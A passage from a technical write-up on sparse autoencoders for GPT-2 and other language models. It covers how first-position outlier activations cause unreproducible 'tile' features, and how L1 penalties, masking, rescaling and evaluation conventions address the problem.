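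d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u
d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

If a is positive, let the encoder give both features the coefficient a/(2 cos θ). Their sum is

a/(2 cos θ) · (d₊ + d₋) = a/(2 cos θ) · 2 cos θ · v = av

The parts along u cancel, and the reconstruction is exact. For negative a, the proof adds two more features that point the opposite way. The encoder only has to compute v·x and divide it by 2 cos θ, which a single layer can do.

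With a = 3,000 and θ = 60°, both coefficients are 3,000. One feature contributes 1,500v + 2,598u and the other contributes 1,500v − 2,598u. Any of the infinitely many directions perpendicular to v in the 768-dimensional space would work equally well in place of u. If a second SAE uses a direction u′ that is perpendicular to both v and u, it also has zero error, but each of its two features has a cosine similarity of only cos² θ, or 0.25, with those of the first SAE.

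The cancellation also makes each feature look important when an experimenter removes it:

| Features removed | Total squared error | Squared error outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 9,000,000 | 6,750,000 |
| Both | 9,000,000 | 0 |

Removing one feature leaves 2,598 units of u uncancelled, whereas the content of an ordinary vector typically has a length of about 65. The next component then receives a vector pointing in a direction that GPT-2 never produced.

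This proof shows only that these solutions have the same loss. It assumes an isolated signal and no bias terms, while a real SAE has to encode everything else with the same dictionary. It also does not show which solution training will reach, so the rest of the case depends on experiments.

### The features that rebuild PC1 in GPT-2

Delisle and Tan trained five TopK SAEs on the output of block 6 of GPT-2 small, using five million tokens from WikiText-103 for each. Every SAE had 3,072 features, 64 of them active at a time. The SAEs differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the data.

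To rank the features, they set each one to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and measured the increase in GPT-2's next-token loss. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

| Features, ranked by importance | Percentage that recur in another run |
|---|---|
| Top 10 | 10.0% |
| Top 50 | 5.5% |
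| Top 150 | 45.8% |
| Top 300 | 60.1% |
| Whole dictionary, apart from inactive features | 46.6% |

About 47 of the 50 most important features have no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The problem affects only the very top of the ranking, as about 66% of features ranked 51 to 150 have a match. A separate experiment with ten seeds again gave a match rate of 5.5% for the top 50, with a 95% interval of 5.0% to 8.1%.

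The features that do not recur are mostly those that point partly along PC1. Delisle and Tan define a feature's PC1 alignment as the squared cosine between its decoder direction and v. They call features with intermediate alignment "tiles", because together they cover PC1. GPT-2's SAEs have about 65 features with an alignment between 0.01 and 0.3. Only 2.7% of these features recur in another run, yet the group makes up about 94% of the top 50. The one or two features per SAE with a higher alignment recur 95% of the time.

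Tiles rarely match because their components along PC1 are too small to make them similar on their own. If two features have alignments p and q, these components contribute √(pq) to their cosine similarity. When both alignments are below 0.3, the contribution is also below 0.3, so the features can reach a similarity of 0.7 only if their components outside PC1 are similar too. Reconstructing PC1 doesn't require that similarity, because the outside components can point in any directions as long as they cancel.

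Nearly all the features active at the outlier positions are tiles. On vectors longer than 752, an average of 63.1 of the 64 active features had a PC1 alignment of at least 0.01, compared with 2.9 on ordinary vectors. This leaves almost none to represent the first token itself. Ordinary positions lose much less, because they activate few tiles and tiles make up only about 2% of the dictionary. The SAE has no outlier to tile if training leaves out the first position or uses a PC1 bypass.

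### Where the tiles come from and why removing them matters

The differences between seeds probably start with the initial weights. Delisle and Tan gave every feature a random decoder direction and used the same direction for its initial encoder weights. At an outlier position, the 64 features with the largest initial coefficients are therefore those that happen to point most nearly along PC1, and they differ from seed to seed. TopK sets all other coefficients to zero, so training adjusts these 64 to reconstruct the outlier.

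This explanation predicts that the number of tiles should depend on k, the number of active features, and not on the size of the dictionary. The experiment with ten seeds mostly agrees:

| GPT-2 SAE | Median number of tiles |
|---|---|
| Standard (3,072 features, k = 64) | 65 |
| Half as many features | 65.5 |
| Twice as many features | 64 |
| k = 32 | 35 |
| k = 128 | 70.5 |

The last row fits less well, because doubling k adds only a few tiles. Delisle and Tan got stronger evidence by training SAEs in which one feature started exactly along PC1 and could then train freely. The median number of tiles fell from 65 to one, and the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 5.5% to 68%. However, reconstruction got worse, with content FVU rising from 0.149 to 0.165, and the number of features in use fell from 2,864 to 2,106.

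Another test checked whether tiles appear important because their removal breaks the cancellation. Delisle and Tan took the top 50 features of one SAE and removed only part of each feature's contribution, one feature at a time. They then added up the 50 increases in loss:

| Part of each contribution removed | Sum of the increases in loss |
|---|---|
| All of it | 4.834 |
| Only the part along PC1 | 0.055 |
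| Only the part outside PC1 | 4.713 |

Nearly all the damage comes from the part outside PC1. The part along PC1 probably has so little effect because removing it mainly shortens the first-position vector, and layer normalization cancels changes in length. A high importance score for a tile is therefore poor evidence that GPT-2 uses the tile's direction. The ranking also depends on setting features to zero, and some other ablations give more reproducible results.

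### How far the results on reproducibility extend

These findings come from one preprint, and its GPT-2 SAEs are small. The wider ones had 6,144 features, a quarter as many as Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs. The main experiments used one corpus, whose short entries made first positions unusually common. Tiling should not require short texts, because the first position still accounts for most of the variance in a 1,024-token sequence. The exact percentages may change with wider SAEs or other data.

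Other work confirms that SAE features vary between seeds but differs on which ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features recurred between runs. Most of the variation between runs therefore cannot come from tiles. Even in GPT-2, about half of the non-tile features do not recur.

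Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report nearly the opposite relation between reproducibility and importance. Across several models, layers and SAE types, stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable features had little effect individually. The two results are compatible if tiles are a small exception. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility over the whole dictionary, ranging from 0.11 to 0.19 in every model. The top of the ranking showed the reverse only in models with a dominant PC1.

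Gerasimov and colleagues add that unstable features tend to span the same low-dimensional subspaces in every run, even though the individual features differ. This seems to hold only weakly for features aligned with PC1 in GPT-2. Delisle and Tan compared the subspaces spanned by a wider group of 455 such features and found an agreement of 0.683 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.592 expected for random subspaces of the same size.

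Similar overall results from two seeds do not show that the features are the same. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that SAE training on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small was robust to the choice between two seeds, but this finding concerns training runs as a whole. Two SAEs that tile PC1 with different features can have the same reconstruction error and the same number of active features.

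### Which training objectives avoid the problem

The choice of tiles is arbitrary because TopK ignores the size of the coefficients. An L1 penalty removes this indifference. Suppose an SAE rebuilds x exactly as a sum of unit directions dⱼ with non-negative coefficients zⱼ, and let n = x/‖x‖ be the unit vector along x. Taking the dot product of the reconstruction with n gives

‖x‖ = Σⱼ zⱼ (n·dⱼ) ≤ Σⱼ zⱼ

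The two sides are equal only if every active feature points exactly along x. One aligned feature can reconstruct an outlier of length 3,000 with a coefficient of 3,000, while the two tiles at 60° need coefficients that total 6,000. An L1 penalty therefore favours the aligned feature.

Delisle and Tan compared five objectives on GPT-2. BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can have more active features than others. JumpReLU sets a coefficient to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. A gated SAE computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and applies its sparsity penalty only to the first computation.

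| Objective | Top 50 that recur | Whole dictionary | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 5.5% | 46.6% | 64.0 |
| BatchTopK | 17.5% | 42.6% | 63.0 |
| JumpReLU | 11.5% | 42.8% | 65.1 |
| Gated | 11.0% | 41.1% | 56.7 |
| ReLU with L1 | 100.0% | 78.0% | 49.2 |

Only ReLU with an L1 penalty avoids the problem. Its SAEs had fewer active features than the others, which could have affected the comparison. But in a repeat with 60 active features, 99.1% of the top 50 features still recurred. Paulo and Belrose independently found ReLU with L1 more stable than TopK, even at matched sparsity, though they compared whole dictionaries rather than only the most important features.

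A more direct test keeps TopK and adds only a penalty on the coefficients:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖z‖₁

Delisle and Tan trained five GPT-2 SAEs at each of four values of β, keeping the order of the data fixed:

| β | Top 50 that recur | Active features | Content FVU | Features with alignment 0.01–0.3 | Of these, recurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 64.00 | 0.1394 | 65 | 2.7% |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 63.97 | 0.1389 | 97 | 25.9% |
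| 0.1 | 52.1% | 63.80 | 0.1387 | 461 | 63.3% |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 63.47 | 0.1387 | 1,307 | 71.7% |

The share of the top 50 that recurs rises from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error change by less than 1%. This is good evidence that the lack of a penalty on coefficient size causes the instability.

With the largest penalty, the number of partly aligned features grows twentyfold, and they still make up 73% of the top 50. This does not fit the simplest account, in which a single aligned feature replaces the tiles. However, different runs now learn similar partly aligned features. For matched features from two runs, the average cosine similarity outside PC1 rises from 0.165 to 0.831. The penalty evidently makes the choice of directions outside PC1 much less arbitrary, and the proof for an isolated signal does not explain this effect.

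Adding a penalty of β = 0.3 on the coefficients of gated SAEs raised the proportion of the top 50 that recurred from 11% to 98%. Delisle and Tan also applied a penalty of β = 0.1 to only some of the parameters. Of the top 50, 89% recurred when the penalty acted on the parameters that set a feature's strength, but only 10% recurred when it acted only through the encoder weights that the two parts of the gated SAE share.

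A penalty of 0.3 is not a safe default. In the separate GPT-2 experiment with ten seeds, the same nominal penalty made the SAEs collapse. They averaged 0.05 active features per token, with a content FVU of 1.00 and almost no recurring features. A difference in how the two experiments scaled the loss could explain this. It is safer to increase the penalty gradually while monitoring the number of active features and content FVU.

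An L1 penalty also shrinks all positive coefficients towards zero, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. For a single feature that points exactly along an input of length a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest when the coefficient z is a − λ/2. With λ = 5, the penalty takes 2.5 off every coefficient, which is negligible for an outlier of 3,000 but a quarter of a coefficient of 10. Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave lower reconstruction error than ReLU with L1 at the same sparsity, so replacing TopK with ReLU and L1 may improve reproducibility but reduce accuracy. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK avoided this trade-off in the five-seed experiment.

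Neither form of L1 penalty corrects the variance-explained score. At both ends of the penalty experiment, total FVU was about 0.0048 and content FVU was about 0.139. The gap between total and content FVU depends on how much of the variance lies along PC1, so it remains even when every important feature recurs.

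## Leaving the first position out of training

The most direct way to keep the first position from dominating an SAE's loss is to leave its vectors out of the training data. In GPT-2 small, a one-line mask is enough to stop PC1 from dominating the variance, but in some other models the same mask barely changes PC1's share. Even in GPT-2, an SAE trained this way seriously damages the model's performance if someone later inserts its output at the first position.

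### Finding the outliers

Outliers depend on the model, the layer and the way the text was prepared, so it is worth measuring them before choosing a mask:

1. Record activations at the layer where the SAE will train, with the sequence length and BOS setting that training will use. About 10,000 vectors are enough for a first look. Delisle and Tan used 9,811 for GPT-2.
2. Calculate each vector's distance from the mean of the vectors after the first position. For every position, plot the median and the maximum distance on a logarithmic scale. The median reveals an outlier that occurs in every sequence. The maximum also reveals outliers that turn up at varying positions.
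3. Calculate PC1's share of the variance with and without the first positions, and refit the mean and PC1 each time. The share is w = λ₁/(λ₁ + … + λ₇₆₈), where the λs are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix in descending order.
4. If the second share is only a few percent, dropping the first position is enough. If it is still high, list the tokens that have the remaining long vectors.

After block 6 of GPT-2 small, the plot should show a single spike of about 3,000 at index 0, with typical distances of 65 to 75 at other positions. Other layers need their own plots because the outlier should be smaller in the residual stream entering each of the first three blocks and leaving the last one.

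The mask applies only to the recorded vectors. The first token still has to stay in GPT-2's input because later positions attend to it. If a script deletes that token, the next one moves to index 0, receives the first positional embedding and becomes the new outlier.

Let mₜ be 0 at the positions to leave out and 1 elsewhere. The reconstruction part of the loss is then

loss = Σₜ mₜ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² / Σₜ mₜ

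The script should apply the mask before it calculates anything from the activations, including the mean, PC1, any scaling constant and the starting value of the decoder bias. Otherwise the outliers still influence training through those values.

### Which vectors to drop in GPT-2

A mask can drop index 0, drop special tokens wherever they occur, or drop every vector whose distance from the mean exceeds some multiple of the median distance. For GPT-2, the result depends on how the text was prepared:

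| Text | Drop index 0 | Drop end-of-text tokens | Drop vectors above a norm cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No BOS token | Removes the outlier and the first word | Removes nothing, so the outlier stays | Removes the outlier and the first word |
| End-of-text token added as BOS | Removes the outlier and no text | Removes the outlier and no text | Removes the outlier and no text |
| Packed documents, no BOS token added | Removes the outlier, keeps end-of-text tokens inside the sequence | Removes the end-of-text tokens, usually keeps the outlier | Removes the outlier and any end-of-text vector that is long enough |

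Dropping special tokens is the riskiest choice for GPT-2. The outlier comes from the first positional embedding, so an ordinary token at index 0 has it too, and a mask based on token identity will miss that token. With packed documents, a sequence usually starts in the middle of a document, so the mask removes the separators and leaves almost every large outlier in the data.

End-of-text tokens inside a sequence also need attention. The work on removing layer normalization showed that its standard deviation is higher at these tokens. That doesn't establish how long their vectors are at a particular layer, but even a few long vectors could matter. In a packed test set that Delisle and Tan built for another model, Pythia-160M, 22 of 100,000 tokens were separators. If the same share of GPT-2's vectors were as long as the first-position vector, about 46 times the ordinary length, their squared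 lengths would add up to 22 × 46², or about 46,600 times that of an ordinary token, compared with about 100,000 for all the ordinary tokens together. They would make up 32% of the total squared length, even with index 0 excluded.

The PC1 measurements on GPT-2 cannot show whether this happens. Delisle and Tan found the same 3.89% whether or not they also dropped special tokens, but they processed each text entry separately, so there were no separators between documents.

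For GPT-2, the safest approach is to put a BOS token before every sequence, then drop index 0 and any end-of-text token inside the sequence. This way no words are dropped, and the vector at index 0 is always the same. The BOS token takes up one position per sequence, or 0.8% of the data with 128-token sequences. Text used with the SAE later will need the same BOS token, because the token also changes what the other positions attend to.

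### Choosing a norm cutoff

A norm cutoff works without knowing in advance which tokens have outliers, as long as there is a clear gap in length between ordinary and extreme vectors. Delisle and Tan used a cutoff of 752 in GPT-2, well inside the gap between roughly 75 and 3,000. Any cutoff from about five to 30 times the median length should select nearly the same vectors.

The gap can be narrower at other layers. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median on Qwen3-8B-Base. At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs removed the same share of the vectors, about 0.8%. At layer 30, the two lower cutoffs still removed 0.82% and reduced PC1's share from 75% to 8%, but the cutoff of 20 removed nothing. A multiple that works at one layer therefore needs to be checked at others.

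A cutoff can also remove a vector that is long for an unrelated reason. Saving the token and position of every removed vector makes this easy to check. In GPT-2, the list should contain vectors from index 0, perhaps some from end-of-text tokens, and little else.

### Why dropping index 0 fails in other models

Delisle and Tan recalculated PC1's share after dropping the first position, and again after also dropping special tokens. These are the results for sequences of up to 128 tokens:

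| Model and text | All positions | Without position zero | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% | 3.89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with BOS | 96.59% | 2.85% | 2.85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS | 98.24% | 91.25% | 91.25% |
| Gemma-2-2B, with BOS | 76.52% | 66.73% | 14.87% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS | 8.79% | 8.69% | 8.72% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.41% | 88.16% | 88.16% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.65% | 91.60% | 91.60% |
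| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.87% | 99.68% | 99.68% |

Dropping the first position works in GPT-2 and in Llama with a BOS token. It has little effect in Qwen-2.5-7B and the two Pythia models, so these models must also have outliers at later positions.

PC1's share of the total variance, w, can be used to estimate how much of the variance along PC1 comes from later positions. The ratio w/(1 − w) is the variance along PC1 divided by the variance in all other directions. If dropping the first positions barely changes the direction of PC1 or the variance in other directions, the ratio falls by about the fraction of PC1 variance that came from the first positions. In Qwen the ratio falls from 768 to about 312, so roughly 40% of the variance along PC1 comes from later positions. In Pythia-160M it falls from 12.2 to 7.4, so about 60% does, and in Pythia-1.4B about half does. In GPT-2 it falls from 29 to 0.04.

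A direct count on 200,000 test tokens gave similar results. Very long vectors made up 1.40% of GPT-2's activations, 1.88% of Qwen's and 2.87% of Pythia-1.4B's. GPT-2 has one such vector per text entry. If entries contain about the same number of tokens for each model, Qwen has about four for every three entries and Pythia-1.4B about two per entry.

GPT-2's outlier stays at index 0 because it depends on a positional embedding that occurs nowhere else. The Pythia models use rotary embeddings, which encode position by rotating queries and keys inside the attention layers and add nothing to the residual stream. An outlier in these models must therefore come from the token itself or from what attention has collected from earlier tokens, so outliers could occur at several positions in one text. This is an inference from how the models are built, but it fits LLaMA2-7B, whose massive activations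 are not limited to the starting token.

In Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the first position lowers PC1's share to 2.85% if the tokenizer adds a BOS token, but leaves it at 91.25% if it doesn't. Perhaps the BOS token is the only sink when it is present, and several ordinary tokens become sinks when it is missing, though Delisle and Tan didn't test this. A mask checked on Llama text with a BOS token may not work on text without one.

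Gemma's results suggest that position zero does not always hold the BOS token. With sequences of up to 512 tokens, dropping position zero left PC1's share at 70.79%, unchanged to two decimal places, while also dropping special tokens cut it to 11.84%. If the BOS token had been at position zero, dropping that position should have produced most of the fall. The most likely explanation is that the software padded short texts on the left, so position zero held padding and the BOS token came later. With a limit of 128 tokens, more texts would fill the array and have their BOS token at position zero, which fits the partial fall from 76.52% to 66.73% when that position was dropped. A mask should therefore use the array that marks padding to find the first real token of each sequence, instead of assuming it is at position zero.

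Longer sequences also reduce the problem without any mask. Delisle and Tan measured this in Pythia-160M on chunks of different lengths:

| Length of each chunk | PC1's share | After dropping the first position |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 87.61% | 80.04% |
| 512 tokens | 66.63% | 54.99% |
| 2,049 tokens, packed documents | 33.03% | Not reported |

Leaving out the separators in the packed text lowered the share only to 31.59%. For this model, moving from 128-token to 2,049-token chunks lowered the share far more than dropping either the first position or the separators.

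### What happens at a position the SAE never saw

Delisle and Tan tested the effect of masking by removing every training vector whose distance from the mean was more than ten times the median. They then inserted each SAE's output at all positions, including those with outliers. The results are averages over three seeds:

| Model | Content FVU on ordinary tokens: standard → filtered | Next-token loss after splicing everywhere: standard → filtered |
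|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1359 → 0.1338 | 4.11 → 5.32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.2287 → 0.2277 | 3.20 → 3.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.1978 → 0.1952 | 3.04 → 3.77 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2783 → 0.3433 | 2.50 → 2.87 |

In GPT-2, the filtered SAE was only slightly better on ordinary tokens, leaving 1.5% less content variance unexplained than the standard one. A small gain makes sense because the outlier affected only a few features and contributed almost no error by the end of training. In Qwen, the filtered SAE was clearly worse on ordinary tokens, and the experiment doesn't show why.

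The damage from splicing is much larger. GPT-2's loss rises by 1.2 compared with the standard SAE, because the filtered SAE reconstructs the outliers extremely badly. Its total FVU over all positions is 3.53, whereas an SAE that always returned the mean would have an FVU of about 1. Outliers hold about 97% of the variance, so the typical error at an outlier is √(3.53/0.97) ≈ 1.9 times the outlier's own distance from the mean.

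The SAE fails this way because its encoder multiplies the input by fixed weights, so an input 40 times longer than usual produces coefficients roughly 40 times larger on whichever features point in its direction. Training never adjusted those features to add up to the right vector. About 70% of the squared error lies outside PC1, so the reconstruction has the wrong direction as well as the wrong length, and layer normalization does not correct the direction.

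Most of the increase in loss must come from later positions. Only about one prediction in 71 is made at the first position. If those predictions accounted for the whole average rise of 1.2, the loss on each would have to rise by about 85, but guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8. The bad vector most likely disturbs the attention sink and, through it, the attention heads at every later position.

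The same comparison can test whether an SAE of unknown origin was trained on the first position. The test is to run the SAE on the vector at index 0 and calculate ‖x − x̂‖/‖x‖. A value close to or above 100% indicates that training left the first position out. Delisle and Tan's standard GPT-2 SAEs have an average squared error of 247 on a vector of norm 3,000, which gives about 0.5%. The filtered SAEs give about 190%.

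### Passing the original vector through

The remedy is to insert the SAE's output only at the kinds of positions it trained on, and to keep the model's own activation everywhere else:

hₜ = mₜx̂ₜ + (1 − mₜ)xₜ

where hₜ is the vector that the next block receives. With this change, the filtered GPT-2 SAE should give a loss close to the standard SAE's 4.11, since it is slightly more accurate on ordinary tokens and the outliers are now exact. Delisle and Tan did not run this case, so the estimate is untested.

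The reported loss then describes a hybrid model in which some positions have no reconstruction error because they keep their original activations. If every text starts with the same BOS token, this gives the SAE no unfair help, because the vector at index 0 is a constant and anyone could store its 768 numbers with the SAE. If index 0 holds a word, the hybrid model receives the full activation for that word, including information that an SAE might have lost. This affects only one token per sequence, but it still makes the loss slightly lower than an SAE that covers every position would probably achieve.

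Two SAEs are comparable only if the evaluation treats each position the same way for both. To compare a masked SAE with one trained on every position, the evaluator should pass the original vector through at the masked positions for both.

Scores that use a baseline have a further complication. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a common one called loss recovered:

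loss recovered = 1 − (CE_SAE − CE_model)/(CE_zero − CE_model)

The score compares the next-token loss (CE) of the original model, the model with the SAE's output, and a baseline with the activations set to zero. The baseline should use the same mask as the SAE. If the SAE's run keeps the original first position but the baseline sets it to zero, the baseline's loss also includes the damage from destroying the attention sink, which raises the score. In a made-up example, the original model's loss is 3.3 and the SAE raises it to 3.4. If setting every position to zero gives a loss of 8.3, the score is 98.0%. If setting only the unmasked positions to zero gives 7.3, the score is 97.5%.

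When calculating variance explained, the masked positions also have to be left out of both the error and the variance. Passing the outliers through exactly barely changes the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), because they still account for almost all of the variance.

Feature rankings show the same need for consistency. In the experiment with ten seeds, Delisle and Tan trained a set of GPT-2 SAEs without the first position but ranked their features by next-token loss over all positions:

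| Training positions | Positions used for the ranking | Top 50 that recur |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 5.5% |
| All except the first | All | 40.4% |
| All | All except the first | 70.0% |

Masking only the training data helped, but the top features were still no more reproducible than the rest of the dictionary, where 38.1% of features recurred. This is presumably because a ranking over all positions still picks up features that respond to the vector at index 0, which was left out of training. Masking only the ranking helped much more and required no retraining. Delisle and Tan did not report results for masking both, although most people would want to use a masked SAE that way.

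### What the released SAEs did

Public releases differ in how they treat outliers, and some say little about it:

| Release | Activations | Stated treatment of the first position |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs | Residual stream entering each block | None stated in the release post |
| Apollo Research's end-to-end GPT-2 SAEs | Residual stream, including layer 6 | Loss formulas make no exception |
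| GPT-2 attention-output SAEs | Head outputs, joined into one vector | None stated in the release post |
| Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 | Several layers of Gemma models | Start, end and padding tokens excluded |
| Llama Scope | Several layers of Llama-3.1-8B | Start, end and padding tokens excluded |
| Qwen Scope | Several layers of Qwen3-8B-Base | Extreme norms removed, cutoff not specified |

The last three rows follow Delisle and Tan, who evaluated the public SAEs from these projects.

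Bloom's post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* does not specify whether training included index 0 or used a BOS token. In the published results, replacing the activations entering block 6 with the SAE's output raised GPT-2's loss only from about 3.3 to 3.44. If the SAE had not been trained on the first position and the evaluation inserted its output there, the loss would probably have risen much more. This suggests that either training included the first position or the evaluation skipped it. Anyone with the weights could settle the question by calculating the SAE's relative error at index 0.

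If training did include the first position, that position probably dominated the loss less than it would have with a plain squared error. A commenter under the post quoted a line of Bloom's code that divides the squared error by the length of the centred vector. With this division, an outlier 46 times longer than the other vectors counts 46 times as much at the same relative error, instead of 2,116 times. In a 128-token sequence, its share of the early loss falls from 94% to 46/(46 + 127), or 27%.

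The outlier also seems not to have affected the published variance explained, which is 93.90% at block 6. If the score had combined all positions in one ratio, the outlier would have supplied about 94% of the variance, and leaving 6.1% unexplained would mean that the SAE reconstructed almost none of the rest. The much better loss rules that out. Another comment suggests that the code calculated the variance separately for each token, which would explain the figure without any mask.

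**Apollo Research's end-to-end SAEs.** *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, by Braun, Taylor and colleagues, compares three losses on GPT-2 small, using 400,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The loss formulas treat all activations alike, but the training code could mask the first position. The outlier matters more for some of the losses than for others.

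- The local loss is the usual squared error plus an L1 penalty, so a first position without a mask would have its usual large weight.
- The end-to-end loss replaces the squared error with the difference between the next-token predictions of the original and the spliced model. The outlier's length then has no direct effect on the loss, and the L1 penalty makes a shorter reconstruction cheaper.
- A third loss adds squared errors at later layers. GPT-2's outlier persists through most of those layers, so the first position could regain a large weight there.

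This difference could affect one of the paper's results. Braun and colleagues found that purely end-to-end SAEs gave much larger squared errors at later layers than local SAEs with a similar next-token loss, and suggested that the activations take a different path through the network. Part of that gap may come from the first position alone, where a vector of the wrong length adds a huge squared error but barely changes the predictions. Reporting the later-layer errors without the first position would show how much of the gap comes from it.

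Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) released attention-output SAEs for GPT-2 in *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*. These SAEs read the joined outputs of all heads in a layer, before the attention layer's final matrix, rather than the residual stream. At index 0 each head's output is exactly its value vector, which Dial found to be unusually small in GPT-2's middle layers. The first position should therefore contribute less to the squared error than other positions, so masking it matters less for training. Kissane and colleagues do not say how they treated the first position.

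Dropping start tokens works well for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with a BOS token, because it removes most of PC1's dominance. It works less well for Gemma Scope 2. For its SAEs on Gemma-3-1B, Delisle and Tan found a median content FVU 2.1 times the total FVU, which means that PC1 still holds at least 1 − 1/2.1, or about half, of the variance after the exclusions. The corresponding ratios for Llama Scope are only 1.02 to 1.06.

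**Qwen Scope.** This project trained without extreme-norm activations, and the missing cutoff matters less than it might, because Delisle and Tan got the same results with three different cutoffs at the early and middle layers. Forgetting the filter matters a great deal. For one SAE at layer 18, the evaluation gave:

| Vectors evaluated | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.225 | 20.8 |
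| Without extreme norms | 0.329 | 0.337 |

The total score looks better when the evaluation wrongly includes the outliers, because they add even more variance than error. Content FVU shows that the error outside PC1 is then about 20 times the variance there. At layer 7, however, the total score rises from 0.24 to 1.02, which reveals the problem.

A training library's loss function also affects how much a missing mask matters. According to a comment under Bloom's post, dictionary_learning, a public library for training SAEs, at the time minimised the length of the error vector rather than its square. This reduces an outlier's weight as much as the division in Bloom's code does.

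Whichever library someone uses, SAELens and dictionary_learning included, the saved configuration should record the following settings:

- whether the software added a BOS token, and which one
- the sequence length, and whether it packed several documents into one sequence
- which side of a short sequence held padding
- which positions, tokens or norms the mask removed, with the cutoff as a number
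- whether the published loss comes from splicing everywhere or from passing masked positions through

### A failed replication that turned out to concern sequence length

A mismatch can be hard to trace when a release omits such details, as an exchange in the comments under Bloom's post shows. Another researcher evaluated the SAEs for layers 1 and 7 with separate code. The number of active features and the L1 penalty matched the published values, but the loss after splicing was far higher. The researcher thought a bug was about equally likely to be in either codebase.

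They worked through several possible causes:

- **Padding.** If Bloom's average had included predictions on padding tokens, the loss could have looked too good. Bloom replied that his data contained little padding.
- **The wrong activations.** The SAEs read the stream entering each block, which is easy to confuse with the output. The researcher had already checked that the activations from both software libraries were the same.
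- **Different text.** Switching to OpenWebText, the dataset Bloom had used, improved the squared error, but the loss for layer 1 was still very bad.
- **The decoder bias.** When Bloom loaded the other researcher's own SAEs, they performed badly until he adjusted for the bias. The adjustment helped only some of them, and he withdrew the explanation.
- **Variance explained.** Bloom's code had not subtracted the mean before calculating the variance. He corrected this and got nearly the same scores, so it could not explain the difference in loss.

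A third researcher, Logan Riggs, then obtained results close to Bloom's. His tokenization and padding choices were more like Bloom's, so these at first seemed to explain the discrepancy. Riggs then plotted the error against position and found that the cause was sequence length. The SAEs became markedly worse after position 128. Bloom had trained and evaluated on sequences of 128 tokens, while the failed replication used much longer ones. When the researcher behind that replication limited the evaluation to 128 tokens, they reproduced Bloom's results.

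Tokenization and padding therefore contributed little to the disagreement over loss. The separate disagreement over squared error came mostly from different scaling conventions. Nobody in the discussion suggested the first position as a cause, and it could not have explained a failure that begins after position 128, because the vector at index 0 is the same regardless of sequence length.

The other researcher also trained on sequences of at most 128 tokens, but their SAEs for Pythia-70M did not get worse on longer ones. The researcher suggested that the reason might be Pythia's rotary embeddings or their use of training texts of varying length, padded on the left. Another commenter thought the rotary embeddings were the more likely reason. Training an SAE on only 128 positions leaves out the contributions of GPT-2's remaining 896 positional embeddings. Nobody in the thread tested this, though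 Bloom said he would train on longer sequences.

If that explanation is right, the late positions resemble a masked first position. In both cases, GPT-2's positional embeddings produce activations that were missing from the SAE's training data, and splicing the SAE in at those positions raises the loss. The late positions are harder to notice because their vectors are not unusually long, so a plot of norms would not reveal them. Plotting the SAE's relative error at every position up to 1,024 would reveal both problems. The other researcher suggested publishing the increase in loss on text of the training length and on text of arbitrary length, so that users would know how much they could rely on the SAE.

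## Rescaling activations or removing the dominant direction

Someone training an SAE can keep the first position instead of masking it, and change the activations so that this position no longer dominates. They can shrink each long vector to ordinary size, remove the direction that carries most of the outlier, or rescale every direction separately. On GPT-2, these methods change reconstruction error by only a few percent. They improve feature rankings more, and most of that improvement doesn't require retraining.

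### Two operations called normalization

Two different operations go by the name "normalization", and only one of them affects the outlier. Dataset-wide scaling divides every activation by the same constant:

x̃ₜ = (xₜ − μ)/c, with c = √(average of ‖xₜ − μ‖²)

where μ is the mean activation vector. Per-token scaling divides each vector by its own length:

x̃ₜ = (xₜ − mₜ)/‖xₜ − mₜ‖

where every coordinate of mₜ equals the average of the coordinates of xₜ.

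For example, with a first-position vector (3000, 0) and an ordinary vector (39, 52), which has length 65, the dataset-wide constant is √((3000² + 65²)/2), or about 2,122. This calculation leaves out both kinds of mean to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Scaling | First-position vector | Ordinary vector | Ratio of lengths | First position's share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3000, 0) | (39, 52) | 46 | 99.95% |
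| One constant, 2,122 | (1.414, 0) | (0.018, 0.025) | 46 | 99.95% |
| Each vector's own length | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 50% |

Scaling all activations by the same constant leaves the first position's activation as large relative to the others as before. Scaling each token's activation separately to a fixed length preserves its direction but makes all the vectors equally long. In a 128-token sequence, the first position's share of the total squared length then falls from about 94% to 1/128, or 0.8%.

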